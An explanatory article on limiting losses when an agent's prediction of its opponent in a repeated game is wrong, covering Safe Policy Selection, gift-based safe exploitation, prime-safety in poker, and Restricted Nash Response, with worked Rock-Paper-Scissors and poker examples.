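# Safe play in repeated games when the prediction of the opponent is wrong

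## What a wrong prediction costs

In a repeated game, the same players play many times, and each sees the other's last move before choosing the next. An agent can use the opponent's past moves to predict the next one, in the form of a probability distribution, and then choose the move with the highest expected payoff against that prediction. "Opponent" means only the other player, whose interests may clash with the agent's or largely coincide with them. A correct prediction lets the agent get a higher payoff than it could by ignoring the opponent, but a wrong one can leave it with a much lower payoff. An opponent who understands how the agent predicts can make sure that the prediction is wrong.

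McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, studied what happens when an agent that models its opponents meets one it cannot model. They proposed an algorithm, Safe Policy Selection, that bounds the resulting loss. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, studied the same problem in games where the players' interests partly agree, and called their method Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety. Both methods rest on a few ideas from game theory, and Rock-Paper-Scissors is enough to introduce most of them.

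### Strategies, best responses and equilibrium

In Rock-Paper-Scissors a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. One player's gain is always the other's loss, which makes it a zero-sum game. A player can pick a single move, or it can pick at random according to a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each move. If the agent plays the mixed strategy s₁ and the opponent plays s₂, the agent's expected payoff is

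U₁(s₁, s₂) = Σ s₁(a) · s₂(b) · U₁(a, b),

where the sum runs over every pair of moves a and b.

Suppose the agent predicts that its opponent will play Rock with probability 1/2, and Paper and Scissors with probability 1/4 each. Paper then has an expected payoff of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, Rock has 0 and Scissors has −1/4. Paper is the best response to the prediction because it has the highest expected payoff against it. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. In the only equilibrium of Rock-Paper-Scissors, both players choose each move with probability 1/3 and have an expected payoff of 0.

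### Fictitious play and how to beat it

The simplest way to predict an opponent is to count their past moves. Fictitious play, which G. W. Brown devised around 1950 to solve zero-sum games, takes the share of past rounds in which the opponent played a move as the probability that they will play it next. It then chooses a best response to those probabilities. This works well against an opponent who draws every move from one fixed distribution, because the observed shares approach that distribution and the agent ends up playing the best response to it.

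An opponent who knows the rule can keep the same tally, work out the agent's next move and beat it. The table shows six rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which the agent breaks ties between equally good moves in favour of Rock.

| Round | Opponent's past moves (Rock, Paper, Scissors) | Agent plays | Opponent plays | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | Rock | Paper | −1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | Rock | −1 |
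| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | Paper | Scissors | −1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | Rock | Paper | −1 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 1 | Scissors | Rock | −1 |
| 6 | 2, 2, 1 | Paper | Scissors | −1 |

The cycle can repeat forever. The agent loses every round even though its tally describes the opponent's play well, since after every third round each move makes up exactly one third of the tally. The agent's mistake is to treat the next move as an independent draw from those frequencies. If it broke ties at random, it would come out even on average in rounds 1 and 4, when all the moves are tied, but it would still lose the other four rounds.

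In *Planning Against Fictitious Players in Repeated Normal Form Games*, Munoz de Cote and Jennings (2010) attributed the weakness of fictitious play to abrupt changes in its best response. A fictitious player repeats one move while its tally of the opponent's moves changes, then switches once the tally passes the point at which two moves look equally good. An opponent who keeps the same tally can predict the switch. They worked through a zero-sum game with two moves for each player, using a variant of fictitious play that best-responds to only the last two moves. By repeating a cycle of three moves against it, a player who plans ahead earns 2 in every round, the largest payoff in the game, compared with 2/7 from equilibrium play. For standard fictitious play, which remembers all past moves, they gave an algorithm that finds an exploiting sequence in polynomial time when the game has two players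 with two moves each.

Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Conditional Universal Consistency*, observed that every deterministic rule has this problem, however it counts the opponent's past moves, because an opponent who can work out the rule's next move can choose the most damaging reply. Some randomising is therefore necessary, though perhaps not very much. *Consistency and cautious fictitious play* (1995), also by Fudenberg and Levine, studies an agent that gives every move some chance of being played, and that chance rises exponentially with the move's payoff against the tally of the opponent's past moves. Whatever the opponent does, the agent's payoff is never much below the best it could have had against the opponent's historical frequencies, or much below the payoff to which a hostile opponent could hold it.

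### The safety value

The safety value of a game is the highest expected payoff that the agent can guarantee whatever the opponent does:

V₁ = max over s₁ of [ min over m₂ of U₁(s₁, m₂) ],

where s₁ ranges over the agent's mixed strategies and m₂ over the opponent's moves. Single moves are all that the minimum has to cover, because a mixture can never hurt the agent more than the worst move in it. A strategy that reaches this guarantee is a maximin strategy. In Rock-Paper-Scissors it is the even mix of the three moves, with a safety value of 0. An agent that plays Rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each has a lower floor, since an opponent who always answers with Paper holds it to −1/4.

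A maximin strategy does not use a prediction of the opponent, so it cannot benefit from an accurate one. McCracken and Bowling reran the programs from the first International RoShamBo Programming Competition, a Rock-Paper-Scissors contest, in fifty round-robin tournaments with 1,000 games per match. One of the 25 programs chose at random, which is maximin play, and placed 20th. The other 24 tried to model their opponents. Most of them did better than the random player, but five finished with negative total scores and would have done better playing at random.

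### Equilibrium play outside zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategies are the same as the maximin strategies, so equilibrium play guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. It may not do so in other games, such as coordination games and mixed-motive games. A coordination game has several equilibria, and both players lose if their choices fail to match. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly conflict and partly agree.

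Tennenholtz (2002), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, analysed a small coordination game in which two players vote for a leader and both get nothing if they disagree. Suppose agreement on candidate A gives the agent 2 and the opponent 1, while agreement on candidate B gives the agent 1 and the opponent 2. The agent's maximin strategy is to vote for A with probability 1/3, which yields an expected 2/3 however the opponent votes. The game also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which the agent votes for A with probability 2/3 and also expects 2/3, but only if the opponent votes for A exactly one third of the time. If the opponent always votes for B, the equilibrium strategy yields 1/3, while the maximin strategy still yields 2/3.

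The two remaining equilibria are both players voting for A and both voting for B. Each gives the agent more than 2/3, but either is risky. An agent that always votes for A while its opponent always votes for B gets 0 in every round, even though both are playing equilibrium strategies. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) makes the general point that an opponent can depart from the agent's equilibrium without being foolish. The opponent may value the outcomes differently, use an algorithm that only approximates an equilibrium, or have settled on a different equilibrium.

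Playing safe gave up little in the voting game compared with the mixed equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved more generally that in two-player games with two moves each and no payoff ties or dominated moves, the safety value equals the payoff of a Nash equilibrium whenever the maximin strategy has to randomise. When the maximin strategy is a single move, the safety value can fall below every equilibrium payoff.

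In Chicken, a mixed-motive game, two drivers head for a single-lane bridge. In Ganzfried's version, both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. The maximin strategy is to always swerve, which guarantees at least −1. That is much worse than the −0.1 each driver expects in the mixed equilibrium, where both swerve 90% of the time. But a driver who follows that equilibrium against an opponent who never swerves expects −1.9, nearly twice the loss from always swerving.

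Each of the simple policies therefore has a drawback. A best response to the prediction doesn't protect the agent if the prediction is wrong, and maximin play ignores whatever the agent has learnt. Damer and Gini argue that a Nash strategy only makes sense if the prediction is wrong and the opponent happens to be playing the same equilibrium. That seems too harsh for zero-sum games, where the Nash strategy is also the safe one.

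### Three opponents for testing a strategy

A strategy that responds to a prediction can be judged by its expected payoff against three opponents. The first plays as predicted, so the agent's payoff against it is the payoff when the prediction is right. The second, the best-responding opponent, knows the agent's mixed strategy but not which move the agent will draw in a given round, and maximises its own payoff. The third, the worst-case opponent, uses the same knowledge to minimise the agent's payoff. Damer and Gini chose the last two because they represent the most unfavourable conditions an agent can face.

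In a zero-sum game, a best-responding opponent and a worst-case opponent behave identically, because U₂ = −U₁ and so whatever maximises U₂ also minimises U₁. When the players have some interests in common, the two can behave differently. If a driver in Chicken goes straight, a best-responding opponent swerves and the driver gets 1, while a worst-case opponent also goes straight and the driver gets −10.

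Damer and Gini built a less extreme example, Rock/Spock/Paper/Lizard/Scissors. Its five moves form a circle in that order, and each beats two of the others and loses to two. A win pays 1 and a loss −1, and in addition both players gain 0.5 when their moves are neighbours on the circle and lose 0.5 when they are not. Two identical moves pay 0. If the agent predicts Rock, its best response is Spock, and the opponent's possible replies have these payoffs:

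| Opponent plays | Agent's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rock (as predicted) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Spock | 0 | 0 |
| Paper (best-responding) | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Lizard (worst-case) | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Scissors | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The worst-case opponent gives up a full point of its own to take another point from the agent. The maximin strategy, which plays each move with probability one fifth, earns 0 against all three test opponents. An agent that treats every opponent as the worst case accepts that 0 and gives up what it could gain from a self-interested opponent. How much it gives up depends on the game. In strongly competitive games, a best-responding opponent is about as dangerous as a worst-case one. In more cooperative games, such as the voting game above, Damer and Gini consider prediction errors less serious because the opponent has less to gain from deception.

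### Harmless errors and exploited errors

Some prediction error is unavoidable. In the dissertation *Cooperation in Games*, Damer (2019) notes that an agent generally cannot expect to predict another agent as complicated as itself. If two players each tried to model the other perfectly, each model would have to contain a model of the other's model, and so on without end.

Many wrong predictions do no damage. Damer and Gini give the example of an opponent that plays a mixed strategy, using the digits of π as its source of randomness. Its moves follow a fixed sequence, so predicting a mixed strategy is strictly wrong. But no agent could consider every such sequence, and treating the opponent as random works well. They argue that the errors that matter in practice are those in which the opponent exploits the agent's response, either to raise its own payoff or to lower the agent's. They set aside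 errors where the opponent's unpredicted behaviour helps the agent or hurts only the opponent.

This is a useful way to decide which opponents to guard against, but it misses those that defeat the agent by accident. In matching pennies, the agent scores 1 if it guesses which side of a coin the opponent will show, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the opponent alternates, starting with heads, and the agent uses fictitious play, guessing the side it has seen more often, or tails when the tally is level. It guesses tails in the first round and sees heads. Heads now leads, so it guesses heads and sees tails, which levels the tally again. The agent never scores, whereas guessing at random would win half the time. The digits of π are harmless because they have no connection with the agent's next guess, but the alternating sequence happens to be the opposite of every guess, so the agent does as badly as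 it would against an opponent trying to exploit it.

### Safety and risk aversion

Safety here means a lower bound on the agent's expected payoff. It does not limit what the agent can lose in a single round, and the maximin player in Rock-Paper-Scissors still loses one round in three on average. Risk aversion is a preference about the spread of payoffs. A risk-averse learner gives extra weight to bad or variable results and may accept a lower average payoff in exchange for less variation.

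The usual defence of maximin play appeals to caution rather than spread. *Justifying optimal play via consistency* (2019) quotes a passage that applies this defence to a player with "no valid basis for assigning probabilities to his opponent's decision". An agent with a prediction is not quite in that position, because it has a basis, though an unreliable one.

The voting game shows how much safety can differ from low variation in payoff. Voting for A is unsafe because the payoff falls to 0 if the opponent votes for B. But an agent that is sure its opponent will vote for A expects a payoff of 2 every time, so a learner that disliked variable payoffs and trusted its prediction would be content to vote for A. The maximin strategy guarantees an expected payoff of 2/3, but its payoff varies against an opponent who votes for A, with 2 in a third of the rounds and 0 in the rest.

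## Limiting the loss with a risk budget

A best response to the prediction and a maximin strategy are two extremes. An agent can settle anywhere between them by deciding how much it is prepared to lose if the prediction is wrong. McCracken and Bowling call a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff is never more than ε below the safety value, whatever the opponent does:

U₁(s₁, m₂) ≥ V₁ − ε for every opponent move m₂.

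The number ε is the agent's risk budget. With a budget of 0, only maximin strategies qualify. Let β be the gap between the safety value and the lowest payoff in the game. With a budget of β or more, every strategy qualifies, because no payoff is more than β below the safety value. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the safety value is 0 and the lowest payoff is −1, so β is 1.

Suppose the agent is certain that its opponent will play Rock, and its budget ε is at most 1/3. The best ε-safe strategy against Rock plays Paper with probability 1/3 + ε, Rock with probability 1/3 and Scissors with probability 1/3 − ε. It gains 2ε if the opponent plays Rock and loses ε otherwise, so it gains on average if the opponent plays Rock more than a third of the time. With a larger budget, the agent never plays Scissors and plays Paper with probability (1 + ε)/2, which reaches 1 when the budget is 1.

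A budget that never changes is a poor compromise. At ε = 0.1, an opponent who always finds the most damaging reply takes 0.1 points a round, or 100 points over 1,000 rounds. When the prediction is right, the same agent earns only 0.2 a round, although Paper alone would earn it 1. McCracken and Bowling's answer was to let the budget rise and fall with the agent's results. (Restricted Nash Response, the subject of the next section, sets a prediction weight instead of a budget.)

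### Safe Policy Selection

Their algorithm, Safe Policy Selection, starts with a budget of ε(1) = f(1), where f(t) is a small allowance for round t. In each round the agent takes four steps:

1. Among all the strategies that are ε(t)-safe, choose the one with the highest expected payoff according to the model of the opponent.
2. Draw a move from that strategy and play it.
3. Observe the opponent's move and update the model.
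4. Set the next budget by the rule

ε(t+1) = ε(t) + f(t+1) + U₁(s(t), m(t)) − V₁,

where s(t) is the mixed strategy the agent used and m(t) is the move the opponent made.

The budget therefore grows when the agent does better than its safety value and shrinks when it does worse. The payoff in the rule is the expected payoff of the mixed strategy against the opponent's actual move, so an unlucky draw in step 2 does not reduce the budget. The agent has to know its own payoffs and see the opponent's moves, but not know what the opponent wants. Any prediction method can supply the model.

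The allowance must always be positive, and its average over all rounds must shrink towards zero. McCracken and Bowling chose f(t) = β/t. In informal experiments, they found that opponents could exploit the player more in the short run when the allowance shrank more slowly.

The table follows four rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which the agent's model stubbornly predicts Rock every time.

| Round | Budget | Agent's strategy (Rock, Paper, Scissors) | Opponent plays | Agent's expected payoff | Next allowance | Next budget |
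|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | −1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4, 3/4, 0 | Scissors | −1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | Rock | 2/3 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| 4 | 5/4 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | −1 | 1/5 | 9/20 |

The agent begins with enough budget to trust its model completely, but two bad rounds make it hedge. The correct prediction in round 3 then adds enough to the budget for another full bet, which fails. If the opponent had played Scissors in every round, the budget would have fallen to 1/4 in round 4, 1/5 in round 5 and so on, always equal to the current allowance.

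Even after a long losing run, the agent can still exploit an opponent who becomes predictable. By round 500 of such a run, the budget has fallen to 0.002. But while the budget is small, correctly predicting a single move gains 2ε, so the budget at least triples each time, and six correct predictions in a row bring it back above 1.

### Why the total loss is bounded

The agent can never lose more than ε(t) in round t, because it only uses ε(t)-safe strategies. Even after the worst possible round, the next budget is therefore at least f(t+1). Adding up the update rule over T rounds gives

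Σ [V₁ − U₁(s(t), m(t))] = f(1) + … + f(T+1) − ε(T+1) ≤ f(1) + … + f(T),

where the sum on the left runs from round 1 to round T and measures the agent's total shortfall against its safety value. The inequality holds because ε(T+1) is at least f(T+1). McCracken and Bowling's own proof covers an opponent who takes the whole budget in every round, which makes the shortfall exactly equal to the sum of the allowances. The argument from the update rule shows that no other opponent can do more damage.

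With f(t) = β/t, the total is roughly β(ln T + 0.58). In Rock-Paper-Scissors, this is about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds and 14.4 over a million. The fictitious player in the previous section lost every round to an opponent keeping the same tally, so it would have lost 1,000 points in 1,000 rounds. If it had used Safe Policy Selection with the same predictions, its expected loss could not have exceeded 7.5 points.

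The proof does not depend on the opponent's payoffs, so the bound also applies to coordination and mixed-motive games, where an agent may even build up its budget by cooperating. An opponent can lose on purpose to enlarge the budget and then win the points back, but it cannot push the total shortfall past the bound. The bound requires the same game in every round. McCracken and Bowling warn that the guarantee no longer holds when a move also changes the situation the players face next.

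### The Rock-Paper-Scissors tournament

McCracken and Bowling used the competition programs described earlier to test whether this protection hinders a good model. They added Safe Policy Selection to one modelling program at a time, left its opponents unchanged, and averaged its scores over another fifty tournaments. Each program recommends a single move, so the agent played the strategy that gave that move the highest probability within the budget. Linear programming finds this strategy quickly because every limit on the loss is a linear constraint.

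Fifteen of the 24 programs scored significantly higher with Safe Policy Selection. Four scored lower, but none of the drops was statistically significant, and the largest was 26 points. All 24 finished with positive totals, including the five that had finished below zero on their own. The table shows total scores for six of the programs, along with scores for Hedge, another method of protection.

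| Program | Alone | With Safe Policy Selection | With Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iocaine Powder | 4,123 | 4,116 | 3,932 |
| ACT-R Lag2 | 1,790 | 1,784 | 1,373 |
| RussRocker4 | 1,583 | 2,731 | 2,424 |
| Marble | 808 | 2,090 | 1,443 |
| Knucklehead | −5,810 | 154 | −550 |
| Peterbot | −19,674 | 101 | −1,309 |

Safe Policy Selection lifted RussRocker4 from 11th place to 4th by reducing its losses to strong programs. On its own, RussRocker4 lost to Iocaine Powder by 519 points and to Phasenbott by 530. With Safe Policy Selection, it lost by 14 and 6. Its wins over weak programs hardly changed: it beat Knucklehead by 477 points without Safe Policy Selection and 478 with it, and Peterbot by 992 both times.

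A loss of 14 is larger than the bound of 7.5, but the bound applies to expected payoffs, while the match scores depend on the moves the programs randomly drew. The score of 1,000 nearly random games has a standard deviation of about 26 points, so even an average over fifty matches can easily be off by 3 or 4.

In matches that a program was already winning, the protection reduced its winning margin by an average of 4.5 points, which McCracken and Bowling compare to an insurance premium. The reduction was much larger in two matches against Peterbot, where Knucklehead's margin fell from 803 to 279 and ACT-R Lag2's from 397 to 196. McCracken and Bowling suggest that even a slight change in one program's behaviour can trigger a different style of play in another. This effect can also help, as when Peterbot's 794-point loss to a program called Inocencio became a 228-point win.

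Hedge is a no-regret algorithm, so in the long run its average payoff is at least as high as that of its best option. Here it had two options, playing at random and following the model, and it gave a higher probability to whichever had the higher payoff so far. It also helped the weak programs, but it significantly lowered the scores of five of the stronger ones. Safe Policy Selection did significantly better than Hedge for 16 programs and significantly worse for one.

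McCracken and Bowling point out that Hedge can only switch between the strategies it has, whereas Safe Policy Selection can use any strategy within the budget. Hedge also has a looser guarantee against loss, which they give as √(2T ln K) for K options over T rounds, or about 37 points for two options over 1,000 rounds. But Hedge guarantees that the agent will eventually do about as well as its model would have done, and no such proof exists for Safe Policy Selection. The evidence that Safe Policy Selection does well against predictable programs comes only from experiments on a single game.

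Later work has brought the two kinds of guarantee closer together. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) combines regret minimisation with minimax play to exploit weak opponents in repeated zero-sum games with "essentially no expected risk". *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (Wang, Boularias, Mülling and colleagues, 2011) describes an agent that keeps a set of strategies that very probably includes the opponent's real one, and exploits the opponent more as observations accumulate. Its expected payoff stays above the minimax value with high probability, which is weaker than a guarantee that holds whatever the opponent does.

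### Gifts and finite games

An agent using Safe Policy Selection is only certain to average its safety value as the number of rounds goes to infinity. Over ten rounds, the allowances add up to 2.9β, so in Rock-Paper-Scissors the agent could lose an average of 0.29 points a round. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, regard this as the method's main theoretical drawback.

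An agent that must not fall below the safety value at all, even in a short game, has no allowance and starts with a budget of 0. Such an agent can sometimes still exploit its opponent, as Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed in a 2012 conference paper and its journal version, *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). This isn't obvious, since every departure from maximin play carries some risk, and in 2011 they had conjectured that it was impossible.

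Their solution relies on what they call gifts. In a zero-sum game, an opponent's strategy is a gift if it fails to be a best response to at least one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. By playing that equilibrium strategy, the agent takes no risk and still earns more than the value of the game. It can then risk the surplus on exploiting the opponent.

Rock-Paper-Scissors has no gifts, because its only equilibrium strategy, the even mix, earns exactly 0 against every move. The agent can therefore never build up a surplus without taking a risk first, so all the exploitation in McCracken and Bowling's tournament depended on the allowance.

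Suppose the opponent had a fourth move, Forfeit, which gave the agent half a point whatever the agent played. The even mix would still be the agent's only maximin strategy, and the safety value would still be 0. If the opponent forfeited once, the agent's budget would rise from 0 to 1/2. If the agent then predicted Rock, it could play Paper with probability 3/4 and Rock with probability 1/4. If the opponent played Scissors instead, the agent would lose the half point it had won, and its budget would return to 0. If the opponent played Rock as predicted, the budget would rise to 5/4.

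Ganzfried and Sandholm call this rule Risk What You've Won in Expectation. Writing k(t) for the budget, it starts from k(1) = 0 and sets

k(t+1) = k(t) + U₁(s(t), m(t)) − V₁.

In each round, the agent plays the best response to its model of the opponent among the k(t)-safe strategies. This is Safe Policy Selection with f(t) set to zero. The budget never becomes negative because the agent never risks more than it has. After T rounds, its total expected payoff is T·V₁ + k(T+1), which is at least T times the safety value, even when T is small.

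They also proposed two more cautious ways of using the surplus. In Best Equilibrium and Full Exploitation When Possible, the agent plays the equilibrium strategy that does best against its model of the opponent until the surplus is large enough for an unrestricted best response to be safe. In Best Equilibrium Followed by Full Exploitation, it saves its surplus for the final rounds.

Poker makes the risk budget harder to track, because the agent sees how the opponent played the cards it held but not how it would have played others. Jeary and Turrini's versions of the algorithms assume that both hands are visible after each game. They calculate the agent's payoff as if the opponent had been using the most damaging strategy consistent with its cards and moves. The agent may then underestimate its winnings, but on average it doesn't overestimate them.

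### Starting from an approximate equilibrium

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need at least one exact equilibrium strategy to fall back on, and none is available for large games. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so poker programs solve a simplified version that groups similar hands and bet sizes, then translate the result back to the full game. The translated strategy is only approximately an equilibrium, so a perfect opponent can reduce its expected payoff below the value of the game.

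Jeary and Turrini solve this by lowering the standard from the value of the game to v′, the worst-case expected payoff of whatever strategy the agent starts with. The agent gains budget whenever it does better than v′, and its expected average payoff over the whole match is at least v′. They call this guarantee prime-safety.

They tested the idea in enlarged versions of Kuhn poker, a game in which each player gets one card and can make a single bet. One version had six cards, and the agent started from a solution to the game with three, four, five or all six. It played matches of 1,000 hands, repeated 40,000 times, against several kinds of opponent modelled on those in Ganzfried and Sandholm's 2015 paper. One opponent chose its actions at random. A "dynamic" opponent did so for 100 hands, then played a best response to the agent's strategy for the other 900. The table compares the fixed starting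 strategy with the adapted version of Risk What You've Won in Expectation. Payoffs are in pounds per hand. The agent acted first, which is a slight disadvantage.

| Cards in the solved game | v′ | Random opponent: fixed | Random opponent: exploiting | Dynamic opponent: fixed | Dynamic opponent: exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (full game) | −0.061 | 0.141 | 0.270 | −0.041 | −0.035 |
| 5 | −0.072 | 0.050 | 0.371 | −0.060 | −0.035 |
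| 4 | −0.075 | 0.079 | 0.400 | −0.060 | −0.034 |
| 3 | −0.098 | 0.036 | 0.481 | −0.085 | −0.047 |

The exploiting agent did better in every row, even against an opponent who played 100 random hands to mislead it and then began playing to beat it. Surprisingly, the worst starting strategy earned the most against the random opponent, probably because a lower v′ makes the budget grow faster. The agent starting from the three-card solution records a profit whenever its opponent fails to punish that strategy as severely as possible, so it can soon risk large losses by relying on its model.

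Prime-safety is therefore a weaker guarantee than it may sound. In another version of the game, with four bet sizes, the value for the first player was −0.056. An agent that started from a solution with only one bet size had a v′ of −0.297. When it tried to exploit the dynamic opponent, it lost 0.155 per hand. That was less than the 0.223 it lost by playing its starting strategy throughout, but nearly three times the loss it could have guaranteed with an exact equilibrium strategy.

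Saving the budget for the end worked badly against the dynamic opponent, which had stopped playing at random by the time the agent was ready to exploit random play. With an accurate starting strategy in the four-bet game, this agent lost 0.029 per hand, while the fixed strategy lost 0.018. Jeary and Turrini note that the original version had shown the same weakness.

For large games, "Safe Opponent Exploitation" suggests the intermediate method, which plays a full best response only once the risk budget covers the possible loss. This method earned less than the adapted version of Risk What You've Won in Expectation in most of the paper's tests, but it avoids working out the best strategy within a budget every round, which can take a lot of computation.

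### Learning about hidden cards within a budget

All these algorithms limit the damage from a bad model, but the agent's gains still depend on how good the model is. In poker, folding makes good models hard to build. Players who fold don't show their cards, so the hands that reach a showdown are a biased sample. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, gives the example of an opponent who holds either a strong or a weak hand and who calls or folds when facing a bet. The agent sees the opponent's cards only when the opponent calls. If it uses these hands to estimate how often the opponent folds strong cards, it will get zero, whatever the true rate, and more of the same data will only make it more confident in the wrong estimate.

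The agent can correct for this if it knows how often the opponent receives each kind of hand. Suppose the opponent has a strong hand half the time, and the agent takes every hand the opponent doesn't fold to a showdown. If the opponent calls with a strong hand in 20% of deals, it must be folding a strong hand in another 30% of deals. But to reach these showdowns, the agent has to check or call where it might otherwise have folded, and a hostile opponent could exploit that.

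Guo therefore also applies the risk budget to information-gathering. The agent starts from a strategy with a known worst-case payoff and may use only strategies whose worst-case payoff is at most a fixed amount ρ lower. The "safe observation capacity" of a situation measures how often the agent can reach it within this limit, leaving aside the opponent's choices. A larger ρ can raise the capacity, but with diminishing returns.

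The number of hands needed to estimate the opponent's behaviour is roughly proportional to 1/(c · q · w²), where c is the capacity, q reflects how often the opponent follows the line of play instead of folding, and w is the margin of error. If the starting strategy never leads to the situation, halving a small budget doubles the number of hands needed.

Guo tested the method on the last two betting rounds of a simplified hold'em game, with an ante of one chip, a million simulated hands and a ρ of 0.5 chips. One opponent folded too often in the final round. Using only the publicly visible betting, the agent could be confident of gaining at least 0.485 chips per hand over its starting guarantee. By choosing which situations to investigate, it raised that figure to 0.692. Its actual gain was 0.810, close to the 0.828 that an agent with exact knowledge of the opponent's strategy could have gained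 within the budget. When ρ was reduced to 0.1, the agent could be confident of gaining at least 0.271.

The advantage was greatest against an opponent designed to look normal, who called more with weak hands and folded more with strong ones but kept the overall calling and folding frequencies the same. From public betting data alone, the agent had no reason to change its strategy, however many hands it saw. One version of the method also probed situations with no visible anomaly. It detected this opponent in all 30 simulated runs and raised no false alarms in 30 control runs.

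This budget, unlike McCracken and Bowling's, stays the same regardless of earlier results, so a hostile opponent could take ρ in every hand. At 0.5 chips a hand, the permitted shortfall over a million hands is 500,000 chips, whereas the limit in Safe Policy Selection grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The limit per hand holds against any opponent, including one that adapts. But the estimates of the opponent's behaviour assume that its strategy is fixed, and an opponent that knew it was being studied would have good reason to change strategy.

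## Weighing the prediction against a hostile opponent

An agent can estimate how likely its prediction is to be right, instead of setting a budget for how much it will risk losing if the prediction is wrong. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, give the example of a player who has studied a poker program and now faces a new version of it. The player might expect the program to play 75% of hands as it did before, and have no idea how it will play the other 25%. Their method, Restricted Nash Response, assumes the program will play that 25% in whatever way hurts the player most.

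### The modified game

The agent chooses a prediction weight w between 0 and 1. It then solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the prediction with probability w and is otherwise free to do as it likes. In a zero-sum game, a free opponent minimises the agent's payoff, so the agent looks for the strategy s₁ that maximises

w · U₁(s₁, p₂) + (1 − w) · min over m₂ of U₁(s₁, m₂),

where p₂ is the predicted distribution and m₂ ranges over the opponent's moves. A weight of 0 gives a maximin strategy, and a weight of 1 gives a best response to the prediction.

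Suppose the agent predicts that its opponent in Rock-Paper-Scissors will play Rock with probability 0.6, and Paper and Scissors with probability 0.2 each. The table shows three strategies and their payoffs in the modified game at three weights.

| Strategy (Rock, Paper, Scissors) | Payoff if the prediction is right | Worst-case payoff | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
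| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.267 | −0.333 | −0.033 | **0.087** | 0.207 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.3 | −0.02 | **0.26** |

The even mix is best when the weight w on the prediction is below 5/9, the middle strategy is best between 5/9 and 5/6, and Paper alone is best above 5/6. Extra risk is justified when the gain against the prediction, per point added to the worst-case loss, exceeds (1 − w)/w. Moving probability from Scissors to Paper gains 0.8 per point, so it is justified once w exceeds 5/9. When Scissors has no probability left, the agent has to take it from Rock, which gains only 0.2 per point and is justified only once w exceeds 5/6.

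A cruder compromise is to flip a biased coin before each game to choose between the best response and the equilibrium strategy. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) uses this method as a baseline. To keep its worst-case payoff at −1/3 in this example, the agent can play the best response only a third of the time, so it gains 0.133 against the prediction. The middle strategy in the table gains twice as much with the same worst-case payoff.

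Johanson and colleagues proved that this kind of advantage holds generally in zero-sum games. A strategy's exploitability is how far its worst-case payoff falls below the value of the game. Any strategy that does better against the prediction than a given Restricted Nash Response is also more exploitable. Otherwise, it would earn more in the predicted part of the modified game and no less in the hostile part, so the Restricted Nash Response would not have been a solution.

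Setting a weight and setting a risk budget therefore lead to the same strategies, though a weight can be an awkward way to reach a particular budget. To get a worst-case loss of exactly 0.2 in the example, an agent would have to set w to 5/9. At that weight, every strategy between the even mix and the middle one is equally good, so the agent would still have to pick the one whose worst-case loss is 0.2.

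Using a weight makes the strategy much easier to compute. Johanson and colleagues considered McCracken and Bowling's method infeasible even for moderately large games. Existing equilibrium solvers can compute a Restricted Nash Response because it is one player's strategy in an ordinary equilibrium of a slightly altered game. The altered game begins with a hidden chance event that decides whether the opponent must follow the prediction in that hand.

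### Exploitation and exploitability in poker

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states. They used a simplified version with 6.45 billion states, in which each response took less than a day to compute. To model a poker program, they typically watched it play 5 million hands against a player that called and raised with equal probability. They counted how often the program chose each action in each situation, and assumed it would call in situations they had not seen it face.

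They built a best response and a Restricted Nash Response to each of seven programs, then played each response against all seven and CFR5, a near-equilibrium strategy. They chose the weight for each Restricted Nash Response so that the response's exploitability in the simplified game was about 100 millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 per hand. The table shows winnings in millibets per hand. The averages cover all eight opponents, including the one the response was designed for.

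| Program modelled | CFR5 against it | Best response against it | Restricted response against it | Best response, average | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −129 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −148 | 46 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 | 3 | 59 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 | −11 | 58 |
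| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 | 2 | 54 |

Against A60, a very weak program, the restricted response won 489 millibets more than CFR5 did, but its exploitability was about 100. The best response won far more from A60, but it lost 701 millibets per hand to A80, another weak program. When Johanson and colleagues varied the weight, they found that giving up a little exploitation greatly reduced exploitability.

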